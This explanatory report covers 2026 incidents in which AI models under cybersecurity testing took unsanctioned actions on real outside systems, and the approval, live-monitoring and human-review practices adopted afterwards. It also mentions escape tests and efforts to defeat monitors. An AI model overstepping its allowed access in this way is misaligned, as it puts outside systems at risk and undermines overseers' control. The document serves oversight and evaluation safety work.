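In summer 2026, two organisations disclosed that models under test had acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which a faulty set-up had left internet access open. *Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which staff had deliberately allowed access and models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm before each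 evaluation that the test environment is sealed, state what is off limits, and use live monitoring that stops a run and alerts a person. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable.

Requiring a manager's signature would not have been enough in either case. Anthropic and its partner didn't know that internet access was open, so the manager would have approved an inaccurate description. The person who approves a test therefore needs to see both the plan and the result of a check on the environment. AISI had considered the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. An approval should therefore cover one model in one set-up, and lapse when either changes.

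Such approvals take little of the reviewers' time because one decision can cover hundreds of runs with the same set-up. Approving each action would take far more. The runs in Anthropic's incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody can watch thousands of runs that long. Once a test has started, software has to stop forbidden actions, and a person can decide afterwards whether the run should continue. Some tests are risky enough to need a person throughout. For example, Anthropic wants close human supervision when evaluators ask a model to try to escape from its test environment.

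### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official guidance on human checks of automated testing is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It asks evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate grading, because automation can push them towards measuring whatever software can score easily. They should then compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and check models that scan transcripts the same way. It also recommends that people read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and odd results.

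The Network doesn't say how large the representative sample should be, and sample size matters most when harm is rare. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes red-teaming and tests of how models tend to behave, where people disagree most about what counts as a failure.

According to the Network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result doesn't come from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds under real conditions) and reproducibility (others can obtain the result again). A developer that relies on a model judge would struggle to demonstrate internal validity without comparing the judge's assessments with people's, but none of the three requirements specifies how much human review is needed.

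In January 2026, NIST released draft voluntary guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until the end of March. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every aim of an evaluation, though they are useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

American agencies have been more specific about approval before a test. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable AI agents. Organisations should carry out a structured risk assessment before they start, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary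 SI incident practices*. Organisations should also have people and AI systems try to defeat the monitors and, after an incident, confirm that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent.
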